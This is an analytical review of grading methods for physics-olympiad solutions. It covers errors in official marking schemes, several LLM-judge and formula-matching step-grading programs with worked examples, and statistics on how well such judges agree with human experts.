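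Contestants had to read a point off this curve and calculate the mass of the galaxy's central bulge. The official answer is $9\times10^8$ solar masses, within 25%, but an accurate reading just beyond the peak gives a mass above that range. Huang kept the graph but changed the marking to accept any point beyond the peak, with the last 0.1 points given if the mass is within 25% of the value for an exact reading at that point. A grader should do this here because the graph doesn't determine a single mass but still allows a fair test of the reading and the formula.

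In another part of Problem 1, two figures contradict each other. One shows gas that orbits closer to the centre of the Milky Way than the Sun does. Its speed away from the Sun is

$$v_r=v_\odot\left(\frac{R_\odot}{R}-1\right)\sin\ell$$

where $v_\odot$ is the Sun's orbital speed, $R_\odot$ and $R$ are the distances of the Sun and the gas from the centre, and $\ell=30^\circ$ is the direction of view. Since $R<R_\odot$, the gas is moving away and its radio signal should have a lower frequency, a redshift. The other figure shows three peaks at higher frequencies, a blueshift. Lin F. Yang, whom Huang thanks in the paper, independently confirmed this error.

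Huang reversed the frequency axis for his own test and changed the sign in the marking scheme to match. A grader with answers to the original exam can't do that, because the solvers have already chosen which figure to trust, and their choice affects later results. Suppose the shift corresponds to a speed of half $v_\odot\sin\ell$. A solver who takes the gas to be receding gets $R=\tfrac23R_\odot$, while one who takes it to be approaching, as the graph implies, gets $R=2R_\odot$. The grader should accept either sign and the results that follow from it, provided the solver uses it consistently.

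The remaining fault is in the official solution to part B.3 of Problem 3, which calculates the thickness $h$ of a liquid film. The solution correctly starts from $h=2\sigma/(\rho v_f^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the surface tension, $\rho$ the density and $v_f$ a speed that it has already found. After substituting for $v_f$, it should have

$$h=\frac{3\sigma^2t_b^2}{2a^4\rho^2g_0}$$

with $a$ a length, $t_b$ a time and $g_0$ the acceleration due to gravity. Instead it has

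$$h=\frac{3t_b^2}{2a^4}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^3}{\rho^3g_0}}$$

This formula is wrong, because its right-hand side has no units and a thickness must be a length. Yet the next line of the official solution gives the correct numerical value, which comes from the correct formula. A contestant who wrote the same two lines would have reached the correct answer with an error in the written solution.

Huang kept the points as they were and used the correct formula to mark this part. A grader who compared solutions with the official one line by line would reject the correct formula and accept the wrong one. If a model writes the wrong formula followed by the right number, the grader should withhold the credit for the formula and check whether the model could have seen the official solution.

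## How do programs score the steps of a physics solution?

When researchers have too many solutions for physicists to mark, they use programs instead, most of which rely on an LLM judge. These programs differ mainly in what they compare the solution with, and this determines which errors they can catch.

A constructed problem makes the differences easier to see. A block of mass $m$ slides from rest down a smooth ramp of height $h$, then hits a block of mass $M$ and sticks to it. The second block was at rest on a smooth floor, attached to a relaxed spring of stiffness $k$. How far, $x$, does the spring compress? The reference solution has five lines, where $v$ is the first block's speed before the collision and $u$ is the speed of both blocks just after it:

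1. $mgh=\frac12mv^2$
2. $mv=(m+M)u$
3. $u=\dfrac{m\sqrt{2gh}}{m+M}$
4. $\frac12(m+M)u^2=\frac12kx^2$
5. $x=m\sqrt{\dfrac{2gh}{k(m+M)}}$

Two solutions don't follow the reference. The momentum solution doesn't include a speed. The solver finds the first block's momentum $p$ from $p^2/2m=mgh$, notes that the collision doesn't change the total momentum, and writes $\frac12kx^2=p^2/2(m+M)$. These steps are valid, but the solver then drops a factor of 2 and gets the wrong $x$.

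The energy-sharing solution gets the collision wrong. It claims that the blocks lose no energy when they stick, that they share $mgh$ in proportion to their masses, and that only the first block's share goes into the spring:

$$\frac12kx^2=\frac{m}{m+M}\,mgh$$

The collision turns a fraction $M/(m+M)$ of the energy into heat, and the motion of both blocks compresses the spring. The solver wrongly leaves that same fraction with the second block instead of counting it as heat, so $x$ still comes out right.

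### Asking a judge for a number

Yu and colleagues turn each line of an official marking scheme into an instruction to award a certain number of points if the answer meets a certain criterion. Seven of their thirteen exams have such a scheme. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gets the problem, the model's whole solution and one of these instructions, and must reply with only a number. The program repeats this for every line of the scheme and adds up the numbers.

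Each question to the judge is narrow, so the judge never has to assess whether a whole derivation is sound, but this method takes many calls. If each line of the sixteen-line scheme for the EuPhO puck problem became one instruction, grading eight attempts by each of thirty models would take 3,840 calls for that problem alone.

The judge receives neither the official solution nor the other criteria. Its instructions are to award points strictly by the criterion, and they don't cover carrying errors forward. A list of awards also has no obvious place for deductions, such as the 0.2 points EuPhO takes off for each calculation error. The judge gives no reasons, so a physicist who disagrees with a mark can't tell why the solution lost points.

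This method can catch a missing or wrong result that the scheme lists, but not other false statements.

Zheng and colleagues have GPT-4 give the whole solution a single score from 0 to 10. GPT-4 sees the reference solution and the model's solution, but not the question. A correct final answer earns full marks. Otherwise, the score should reflect the proportion of correct calculation steps, but the prompt leaves unclear whether the total is the number of steps in the reference or in the model's solution. If the reference has five steps and the model writes only two, both correct, either 4 or 10 would fit the instructions.

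Making one call per solution takes little compute, and a common ten-point scale replaces the different maximum marks of the official schemes. But the score doesn't show where the solution went wrong. A solution could get a 6 because it used a wrong law at the start or because it made a slip near the end.

### Grading the steps that the model wrote

Xu and colleagues grade each of the model's own steps 1, 0.5 or 0. Three judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) independently divide every solution into steps and grade them, and the process score is the mean of their three results. One judge may count two steps where another counts one, so the program can average their scores for a solution but generally not their grades for a step.

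All three judges are among the eighteen models in the test, so each graded its own solutions. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest process score, 49.6 out of 100, while Grok 4.2 has 47.6 despite getting more final answers right (33.7% against Claude's 28.1%). Claude may write better derivations, or it may grade its own too generously. The average alone doesn't show which, although including the other two judges limits how much one judge's generosity can raise it.

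The step grades also show where a derivation first goes wrong, which Xu and colleagues define as the earliest step graded below 1. On average, this is step 2.48 for Claude Opus 4.6 and step 1.57 for GPT-4o. These numbers would be larger if the judge divided the same solutions into smaller steps. The definition also counts steps that are merely incomplete. By GPT-5.2's grades, for example, the entropy solution to problem 5801 has a "first error" but contains nothing false. Such cases could be common, because 46% of the steps on which Claude lost credit got 0.5 rather than 0.

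A judge that grades the model's own steps can in principle catch any invalid step, including one that the writers of a marking scheme didn't anticipate. But it needs enough knowledge of physics to recognise the error, since the steps of an unfamiliar derivation may have no matching lines in a reference solution. For example, GPT-5.2 overlooked the missing half-wave shift in problem 4716.

### Looking for the expected steps

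Zhang and colleagues start from the reference solution instead. They record for each step the theorem it uses, the quantity it is meant to find, the formula and the resulting value. Their problems average 8.1 steps, and the hard ones average 15.6.

The program then works in four stages, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model:

1. For each reference step, the model searches the solution for the passage that finds the same quantity.
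2. It compares the formula and the value in that passage with the reference. Each is worth half of the step's credit, and the program averages the credit over all steps.
3. For every step with less than full credit, the program finds the place in the original solution that the passage came from. The earliest such place is the first error.
4. The model assigns that error to one of seven types, such as a misapplied theorem or a calculation error, and explains it.

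In one example, a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes and stops 20 m later, in front of a crossing. A line of children 6 m long is walking across the 6 m road at 0.5 m/s, and the task is to find how long the car must wait. The solution correctly gave the braking time as 4 s, but it gave the crossing time as $6/0.5=12$ s, which is the time for one child. The last child also has to cover the length of the line, so the whole group needs $12/0.5=24$ s. If the first child stepped onto the road as the car began to brake, the car waits $24-4=20$ s. The program located the error in the third of the solution's four steps, where the solver ignored the length of the line, and marked the fourth step as inheriting the error.

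Splitting the credit between formula and value is a limited form of carrying errors forward. If the solver had gone on to subtract the braking time from 12 s, the result, 8 s, would be wrong, but the step would still earn half its credit because the reference requires that subtraction.

The description of the first error can also help a model correct itself. On a subset of 200 problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 46.5% on its final answers. When it tried again with only its earlier solution, it fell to 42.8%, but with the location and explanation of the first error it rose to 51.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.6% at first, 52.3% with only its earlier solution, and 58.3% with the error description. These gains don't prove that the diagnoses were good, because the program finds the error by comparing the solution with the reference, and its explanation may give away part of the correct solution.

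The method misses any error that lies between the reference steps and doesn't change their results. It can also report errors that don't exist, because a solver who never calculates one of the expected quantities loses the credit for it.

### Comparing formulas without a judge

The program in *PRISM-PHYSICS* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extracts the formulas from a solution and tests each one against every formula in the reference, without using a language model for the comparison.

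To test whether two equations match, the program first rewrites constants in a standard form, so that a Coulomb force written with $k$ matches one written with $1/4\pi\epsilon_0$. It then picks one variable at random, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, and solves both equations for the variable it picked. If the solutions differ by more than about one part in a million, the equations don't match. The program makes up to forty attempts and accepts a match only after at least ten successful comparisons with no disagreements.

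Line 2 of the spring problem is $mv=(m+M)u$, and a solver might write it as $u=mv/(m+M)$. With $m=4$, $v=10$ and $u=2$, both equations give $M=16$. A solver who forgot that the first block keeps moving might instead write $u=mv/M$, which gives $M=20$, so the program would reject it.

Comparing formulas at random values can still give the wrong result. The program uses positive values because most physical quantities are positive, and negative ones would make it reject some formulas that physicists treat as the same. Read literally, the rule would also treat $v^2=2gh$ and $v=\sqrt{2gh}$ as different, because only the first has a negative solution for $v$, unless the program discards such solutions. Zhao and colleagues report that the program also can't assess explanations in words, misreads some integrals and vector notation, and doesn't recognise that two formulas are equivalent when this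 depends on something else in the problem.

Models are told to use the variables in the problem and to write more formulas and less text, so that their solutions are easier to match. The graded solutions therefore contain less of the explanation a physicist would use to tell a good argument from a bad one.

### Passing credit backwards

Simply counting matched formulas would penalise solvers who skip easy steps. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by storing the reference solution as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each point is a formula, and arrows lead to each formula from those it depends on. A language model chooses the key formulas and draws the arrows, and the result is then checked for mistakes, partly by a language model.

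If $M$ is the set of formulas that the solution matches, $\text{Anc}(M)$ the set of all formulas from which arrows lead to them, directly or through other formulas, and $F$ the set of all formulas in the graph, the score is

$$S=\frac{|M\cup \text{Anc}(M)|}{|F|}$$

where the bars mean the number of formulas in a set.

In the spring problem, line 3 depends on lines 1 and 2, and line 5 depends on lines 3 and 4. Lines 1, 2 and 4 apply general laws and don't depend on any earlier line.

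Suppose a solver writes lines 1, 3 and 4 correctly, leaves out line 2 and makes an error in line 5. Counting only the correct lines gives a score of $3/5=0.6$. In the graph, an arrow leads from line 2 to line 3, so the solver also gets credit for line 2, for a score of $4/5=0.8$. That seems fair, because it would be hard to find the right $u$ without conserving momentum.

The table compares these rules with a third one, which credits every line up to the last match:

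| Correct lines in the solution | Plain count | Everything up to the last match | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 only | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row shows why the arrows are useful. They keep a solver who knows only how to calculate the energy of a spring from getting credit for the collision. The result in the last row is deliberate. The instructions for building the graph require that a correct final answer earn full marks, so every formula must lead to a final answer.

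For a problem with one final answer, the graph score can therefore give partial credit for a wrong answer but never less than full credit for a right one. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, has a step score of 54.1% and a final-answer accuracy of 29.4%. Zhao and colleagues conclude from such gaps that final answers severely underestimate reasoning ability. The gaps show that models earn partial credit on problems they get wrong, but under this rule the step score cannot fall below final-answer accuracy, no matter how many right answers have invalid derivations.

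### A valid method and an invalid one

The table gives the scores, from 0 to 1, that the momentum solution and the energy-sharing solution would get if every judge read them accurately. The assumed marking scheme gives one point each for the energy on the ramp, the conservation of momentum, the energy of the spring and the final $x$. For the method that looks for expected steps, the three assumed steps are finding $v$, $u$ and $x$.

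| What the program does | Momentum solution (valid method, wrong answer) | Energy-sharing solution (invalid method, right answer) |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion at a time, Yu and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The model's own steps, Xu and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| The expected steps, Zhang and colleagues | 0 to 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Graph of formulas, Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 1 |
| One overall mark, Zheng and colleagues | about 0.7 | 1 |

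A physicist would probably prefer the momentum solution, which has one algebraic slip, to the energy-sharing solution, which misunderstands the collision. Two of the programs clearly score the energy-sharing solution higher.

The momentum solution scores well if the judge can recognise a principle in unfamiliar notation, because the criterion "Conserves momentum in the collision" fits both it and the reference. It would score worse under a scheme that awarded the points for the formula for $u$, which it doesn't contain. Official schemes sometimes list several solutions to deal with this, as they do for four of the thirteen exams that Yu and colleagues use, but a list can't include every valid method. Grading the model's own steps avoids the problem, as long as the judge can follow the argument.

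The program that checks for expected steps looks for $v$ and $u$ but finds only $p$. The solution gets between none and half of the credit, depending on how readily DeepSeek-V3 accepts a formula for momentum in place of one for speed. The program might also place the first error at the start of the solution, when the only real error is at the end.

In the graph, the momentum solution scores 0. None of its formulas alone is equivalent to a reference line, because the program has no rule equating $p$ with $mv$. If the solver hadn't dropped the factor of 2, the final formula would have matched and the score would have been 1. So a solution that uses an unfamiliar method can get full marks here, but a slip can reduce its score to 0.

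The energy-sharing solution gets full marks from the graph because a formula doesn't show how the solver derived it. The program compares the solutions of two equations, and the equation for $x$ has the same solutions whether the solver conserved momentum or made two errors that cancel. Once line 5 matches, the program also credits lines 1 to 4, so the solver gets credit for conserving momentum in a solution that never does so. The program deducts no marks for the false claim that the collision loses no energy, because it doesn't penalise formulas that fail to match, and this claim isn't a formula.

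Passing credit backwards from a matched formula to everything it depends on assumes that the solver did the work they didn't write down, as does SQA's practice of giving full marks for a bare correct answer. The assumption fails if the solver recalled the formula, guessed it or reached it by luck. Zhao and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that credits every matched formula and everything it depends on, and nothing else. But the proof takes crediting those dependencies as a condition, so it can't support the assumption behind it.

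A plain count would give the energy-sharing solution only 0.2, but it would give the same score to a competent solver who did the first four lines mentally and wrote down only $x$, because both solutions lack the same four formulas. To tell them apart, a grader has to read what the solver wrote in place of those formulas.

The judges that grade the model's own steps do read it, and they should give 0 to both the claim about the collision and the claim about the spring. The other designs catch less. Programs that look for expected steps credit the value of $x$ but not the formula behind it, which at least makes the mismatch visible. Under the marking scheme, the solution loses the points for momentum and for the spring, but Yu and colleagues use the answer score when it is higher, which restores those points. Zheng and colleagues award 10 out of 10 whenever the final answer is right.

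### A published graph with a wrong line

The example that Zhao and colleagues print in full shows the same effect in a real graph. It has 24 formulas and concerns a charge distribution with the radial electric field

$$E=A\,\frac{e^{-br}}{r}$$

Part (a) asks for the charge density $\rho$ and part (b) for the total charge $Q$. The reference calculates the divergence of this field correctly as far as its tenth formula. Two formulas later it has a different expression, which doesn't follow, and this leads to the answer

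$$\rho=-\varepsilon_0Ab\,\frac{e^{-br}}{r^2}+4\pi\varepsilon_0A\,\delta(\mathbf r)$$

where the last term is a point charge at the origin. That is the right density for a field with $r^2$ in the denominator. The units that the problem gives for $A$ also fit $r^2$ and not $r$, so the field in the problem is probably a misprint. For the field as printed, the density is

$$\rho=\varepsilon_0A\,\frac{e^{-br}(1-br)}{r^2}$$

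with no point charge. The reference solution thus starts from one field and ends with the answer for another.

Suppose the program can parse all the formulas, and two solvers answer only part (a). One correctly uses the printed field and writes down Gauss's law and the divergence. This matches the first ten formulas, directly or through the arrows, and scores 10 out of 24. The other writes the reference's density with no derivation and scores 13.

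The error doesn't affect the answer to part (b), because the total charge is zero for both fields. All the other formulas in the graph lead to $Q=0$, so a solution consisting of that one line scores 24 out of 24, including credit for the wrong density. The solver may not even have to guess the answer, because the language model that wrote each problem's answer instructions was told not to hint at the result, but for this part it wrote, "Your final answer should be $Q=0$."

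## How closely do LLM judges match physicists?

Researchers test an automatic grader by having people mark some of the same solutions. The two sets of marks usually agree well on exam totals but less well on the separate parts of an exam, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the total.

### Totals that match and parts that don't

Yu and colleagues checked their grading on one attempt at the IPhO 2024 theory exam by each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts marked both attempts. So did two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which went through the official marking scheme one criterion at a time. The last row of this table, calculated from the published marks, gives each judge's mean absolute error (MAE) per part:

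| Part | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4, human | Claude Sonnet 4, Flash | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1-B | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2-A | 5.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 2-B | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 3-A | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
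| 3-B | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| **Total** | 24.8 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 18.7 | 18.3 | 14.3 |
| **MAE** | | 0.63 | 0.98 | | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's total mark for Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions is 0.2 points below the human total, but this is because larger differences on the six parts mostly cancel (0, +1.6, −0.5, −0.5, +0.2 and −1.0). The average absolute difference is 0.63 points per part, about 15% of the average human mark for a part. For Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, the total is 0.4 points below the human total and the average absolute difference is 0.40 points per part.

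Yu and colleagues describe the differences between the judge's and the humans' scores as under one point, which is true of the totals but not of every part. On part 1-B, the judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.6 points more than the humans did. On part 3-B, the judge's scores reversed the order of the two models. The humans gave 3.8 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2 to Claude Sonnet 4, while the judge gave them 2.8 and 3.0.

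The totals were also closer than such errors usually allow. If errors of these sizes were equally likely to go either way, the typical difference in Gemini 2.5 Pro's total would be

$$\sqrt{1.6^2+0.5^2+0.5^2+0.2^2+1.0^2}\approx 2.0$$

points, and in Claude Sonnet 4's about 1.3. That matters near a medal cutoff. In the full benchmark, GPT-5 scored 20.2 on this exam and missed gold by 0.6 points.

Yu and colleagues average eight attempts for each published score, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Some of the judge's errors look systematic. It scored both models 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the humans did on each of the two parts of Problem 2, which could happen if it applied some of that problem's criteria too strictly.

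Nearly all of GPT-4o's errors lower the score, so they hardly cancel, and its totals are 5.9 and 4.4 points too low. The gold cutoff was 20.8, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would have won gold with the human marks but only silver with GPT-4o's.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash gave credit only for correct final answers, the totals fell to 18.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. When GPT-4o checked the answers, the totals were 19.2 and 11.1. Step-level grading is supposed to add credit for unfinished work, but GPT-4o's step-level total for Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly lower than the 19.2 it gave for answers alone, so a weak judge can cancel out that benefit.

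The benchmark's published scores use the larger of the answer score and the step score for each problem, but the table compares only the step scores with the human marks. Taking the larger score for each part raises Gemini 2.5 Flash's total for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25.1, moving it from 0.2 points below the human total to 0.3 above. Applying the rule to smaller units, as Yu and colleagues do, could raise the total further but not lower it.

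### A judge fitted to its test

For *ScienceArena*, four olympiad medallists, two for physics and two for chemistry, marked five models' answers. This gave Zhao and colleagues a larger set of human marks to compare with those of LLM judges. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came within one point of the human total for every model on both IPhO 2025 (out of 30) and the 2025 chemistry olympiad (out of 60).

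However, the judges reached this agreement only after the researchers had given them the experts' reasons, made them score each criterion separately and added rules for known special cases. The researchers tuned the judges on the same expert-marked answers they used for the comparison. This shows that a judge can be adjusted to reproduce two experts' totals on a particular exam, but the judge may do worse on an exam that nobody has marked by hand. Zhao and colleagues have no expert marks for the eleven other competitions in their benchmark, and they recommend that experts spot-check the scores when much depends on them.

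The researchers also report a Pearson correlation of 0.907 between the two judges and a mean absolute error of 0.093, as a share of the available points, over 525 marks in physics and chemistry. These figures do not measure agreement with the medallists. Both judges are Google models and may overlook the same errors, so the researchers call the comparison a "narrow same-family diagnostic".

Even these two related judges disagree more on individual parts of the physics exam than their totals show. If they differed by 9.3% of the points on every part, the differences would add up to 2.8 points out of 30. But if each judge scored higher on some parts and lower on others, most of those differences could cancel, leaving the totals less than a point apart.

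In a separate test, six judges each graded one model's answers to the 2026 physics and chemistry olympiads three times. Depending on the judge, 90% to 97% of the items got the same mark all three times. The four judges that could see the original page images differed from one another by an average of only 1.7 percentage points.

That is far below the 9.3 points in the earlier comparison, yet the average correlation was slightly lower, at 0.888. One possible reason is that recent models make few mistakes on these exams. Six of the fourteen models in the main test scored 29.75 out of 30 on IPhO 2026. A judge that gave full marks to answers that good without reading them would be wrong by less than one percentage point on average.

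### Where the errors are largest

Xu and colleagues have the largest comparison with human experts, covering 800 solutions to olympiad-level problems. They compared the experts' process scores with the average from their three judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. These are the mean absolute errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Subject | MAE | Type of answer | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 0.06 | Numerical value | 0.07 |
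| Electromagnetism | 0.08 | Equation | 0.08 |
| Thermodynamics | 0.09 | Symbolic expression | 0.09 |
| Modern physics | 0.12 | Qualitative conclusion | 0.12 |
| Optics | 0.13 | | |

In a five-step solution, an error of 0.06 amounts to a total of 0.3 in step grades, less than the difference between a correct step and a partly correct one. An error of 0.13 amounts to 0.65, more than half the credit for a step.

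The MAE was 0.09 in both Chinese and English, but the error over the whole benchmark is probably a little smaller. Mechanics makes up 58% of the benchmark's problems and optics 7%. Weighting each subject's error by its share of the problems gives about 0.07, so the 800 solutions must have included a larger share from the subjects that are hard to grade.

Optics is also where the models most often go wrong in their first step. The three judges are among those models, and none of them solved more than 21.3% of the optics problems. They have the reference solution when they grade, but it may not help them see an error in a solution that uses another method. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judges' grading errors were much smaller in electromagnetism, where GPT-5.2 was only about one point better at solving problems than in optics and the other two were no better.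 Another possible cause is that optics often depends on phases and the paths of rays, which are hard to check from text. GPT-5.2 made this kind of error when it failed to notice the missing half-wave shift in problem 4716.

The agreement rate was 0.81 between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 0.85 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.87 between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.95 between two human experts. If this undefined statistic is one minus the average difference in process scores, the judges differed from one another by 0.13 to 0.19, more than their average differed from the experts. Averaging the judges' scores would then reduce the error, and a researcher who used only one of the three should expect a larger error than the table shows.

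### Judges that mark their own family

Each of Xu and colleagues' three judges also graded its own solutions and those of other models from the same company. In a smaller experiment, in which models could run code, the researchers left out the judge from the same family as the model being graded. They describe no such exclusion for the main results.

In those results, Claude Opus 4.6's process score is two points above that of Grok 4.2, and none of the judges is related to Grok. Each judge contributes a third of the score, so if Claude, as a judge, overscored its own solutions by six points more than Grok's, that alone would produce the lead. Six points is small compared with the disagreements between judges. The published errors aren't broken down by model, so they don't show whether this happened.

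The marks from Yu and colleagues show no obvious bias by Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the related model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash's total was 0.2 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4. With only one attempt by each model, a small bias could easily go unnoticed.

*ScienceArena* provides a better check on whether a judge favours models from its own family. Three Gemini models lead its overall ranking of fourteen models, and a Gemini model judged the physics and chemistry exams. But the same three models also took the top three places in biology, where a program, not an LLM judge, compares the answers with an official key. On the four exams from 2026, which Gemini 3.5 Flash graded, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with an average of 93.3%, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash (89.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (88.5%). The judge may still have favoured Gemini models, but not enough to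 put them first every time.

### Putting solutions in the right order

A judge that is too strict can still be useful for comparing solutions if it ranks them as a physicist would. Zhao and colleagues tested this for *PRISM-PHYSICS* on 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3, ten from each of seven fields of physics. Two experts scored every solution independently, and a third resolved large differences between their scores. The annotators included an IPhO gold medallist.

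The researchers used Kendall's $\tau_b$, which looks at every possible pair of solutions. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that two graders put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Let $T_1$ be the number of pairs that only the first grader ties, and $T_2$ the number that only the second does. Then

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The three methods had these correlations with the experts:

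| Method | $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|
| Graph of formulas, Zhao and colleagues | 0.346 |
| LLM judge that gives only 0 or 1 | 0.294 |
| Expected steps, Zhang and colleagues | 0.213 |

All three values are low. Without ties, a value of 0.346 would mean that the program and the experts ordered 67% of the pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhao and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that their graph is clearly superior. Their significance tests show that each correlation is above zero but don't compare the correlations with one another. The published p-values imply a random error of roughly 0.1 in each correlation, which is larger than the graph's 0.05 lead over the LLM judge.

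The LLM judge was also at a disadvantage because it graded only the outcome, so it couldn't distinguish between two solutions with wrong answers. Suppose the experts gave no two solutions the same score. If a judge passes a fraction $p$ of the solutions and fails the rest, the highest $\tau_b$ it can reach is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$, even when every solution it passes is better than every one it fails. Using DeepSeek-V3's final-answer accuracy on the whole benchmark, 23.4%, as $p$ gives a maximum of about 0.60. The LLM judge therefore came close to the graph's score even though its own maximum was much lower. We can't tell from this comparison how the graph would do against an LLM judge that grades steps.

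The low value for Zhang and colleagues' method measures something different from the accuracy of over 98% that they claim for their automatic grading in *PhysReason*. They tested their graders against their hand labels of the answer and the first error in 1,000 solutions. The labels don't record how much credit each solution deserves, so a grader can match nearly all of them and still give solutions very different scores from an expert's. Zhao and colleagues also ran their own copy of the method on other problems, with reference solutions that Zhang and colleagues hadn't prepared.

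A grader that is 98% accurate on 1,000 solutions makes 20 mistakes. If 20 of the solutions have a right answer but an invalid step, the grader could miss every one of them.

The PhysLogic measure's correlation of 0.80 with its one physicist is a Pearson correlation, so it isn't comparable with the values of $\tau_b$ above. GPT-4's agreement with the PhoPile instructors can't show that it recognises a bad derivation, because all the graders had to give full marks for a right answer.

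### Are judges too generous with imperfect work?

In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the handwritten electromagnetism solution far more generously than the human marker did, because it gave credit for later work that followed from an earlier error. This kind of grading mistake can only occur when the solution contains an error.

Yu and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, and their comparison shows no general pattern of this kind. The humans rated Claude Sonnet 4's attempt clearly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly stricter with Claude's attempt overall and made smaller errors when grading its separate parts.

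Scores for the next year's exam point the other way. Yu and colleagues' judge and the medallists from *ScienceArena* both graded answers to the IPhO 2025 theory exam by three of the same models, though not the same answers:

| Model | Medallists | Yu and colleagues' judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.1 | 22.7 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 22.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 15.2 | 17.8 | +2.6 |

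The judge appears more generous to weaker models. Qwen3 235B scored higher with the judge than with the medallists, even though Yu and colleagues treat it as a text-only model, whereas *ScienceArena* supplies descriptions of the figures. But part of the gap could come from the rule that takes the larger of the answer and step scores, and part from chance, because the medallists marked only one attempt by each model.

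The same LLM judge can be too generous under one grading procedure and too harsh under another. GPT-4o gave an A to many solutions with wrong answers when it graded whole solutions for *TPBench*, but it gave both olympiad attempts far too few points when it had to grade one criterion at a time. Researchers therefore can't correct for a judge's bias by relying on how it behaved in another study.

Generosity towards weak solutions is also hard to measure, because a judge can't score below zero or above full marks. Any error on a solution that deserves zero must therefore make the score too high, and any error on a perfect solution must make it too low.

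A subtler problem arises when researchers pick out weak solutions by their human marks. Some of these solutions got low marks because the human was unusually strict that time, and an unbiased judge would give them more. Suppose that the judge's and the human's marks both average 6 out of 10 with the same spread, and correlate at 0.8. If the relationship is linear, solutions that the human gave 2 points will get an average of

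$$6+0.8\times(2-6)=2.8$$

from the judge, which looks generous by 0.8 points even if the judge has no bias at all. Researchers can avoid this by having two people mark each solution independently, choosing the weak ones by the first person's marks and comparing the judge with the second. Xu and colleagues already have two experts' grades for 400 solutions, so they could do this without any new marking.

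### Low average error and missed invalid steps

A judge can match an expert's process score while disagreeing about which step is wrong. For example, an expert might grade the five steps of a solution 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, while the judge grades them 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both process scores are 0.8, so the absolute error is zero, even though the judge approved an invalid step and rejected a valid one.

Flawed correct answers also have little effect on an average over all solutions. Suppose that experts grade 1,000 solutions, of which 200 have the right answer. In 20 of these, one step in five is invalid. A judge that misses all 20 errors gives each of those solutions 1 instead of 0.8, which adds

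$$\frac{20\times0.2}{1000}=0.004$$

to its MAE. If its MAE was 0.090, catching every one of these errors would lower it to 0.086. Both values round to 0.09, so a table with two decimal places would look the same for a judge that always finds such errors and one that never does.

On part 2-A of IPhO 2024, Gemini 2.5 Flash may have caught an invalid step behind a right answer. It accepted final answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro worth 5.2 points but gave only 4.7 for the steps, so it must have taken off at least half a point in questions whose answers it considered correct. It may instead have read a criterion too strictly or missed something in the solution. The human mark for the whole part was 5.2, which makes excessive strictness more likely, but we'd need the marks for each criterion to be sure. Under Yu and colleagues' scoring rule, the deduction would not have shown in the final score because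 the answer score was higher.

A proper test would use only solutions with correct final answers. Two physicists would label every step as valid, invalid or skipped, without seeing the judge's grades, and then settle their differences. The judge would grade the same steps. The researchers could then report the judge's sensitivity (the share of flawed solutions it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound solutions it flags by mistake).

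Here is an invented result for 300 correct answers, 30 of them flawed:

| | Judge flags an invalid step | Judge flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed according to the physicists** | 21 | 9 |
| **Sound according to the physicists** | 27 | 243 |

The judge's sensitivity is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. It agrees with the physicists on 264 of the 300 solutions, or 88%. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on 270, or 90%, so it would score higher on percentage agreement despite catching no errors.

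This judge would report that 48 of the 300 correct answers, or 16%, are flawed, when the true share is 10%. More than half of its flags are false alarms. But if $f$ is the share it flags, $s$ its sensitivity and $a$ its false-alarm rate, researchers can recover the true share:

$$\frac{f-a}{s-a}=\frac{0.16-0.10}{0.70-0.10}=0.10$$

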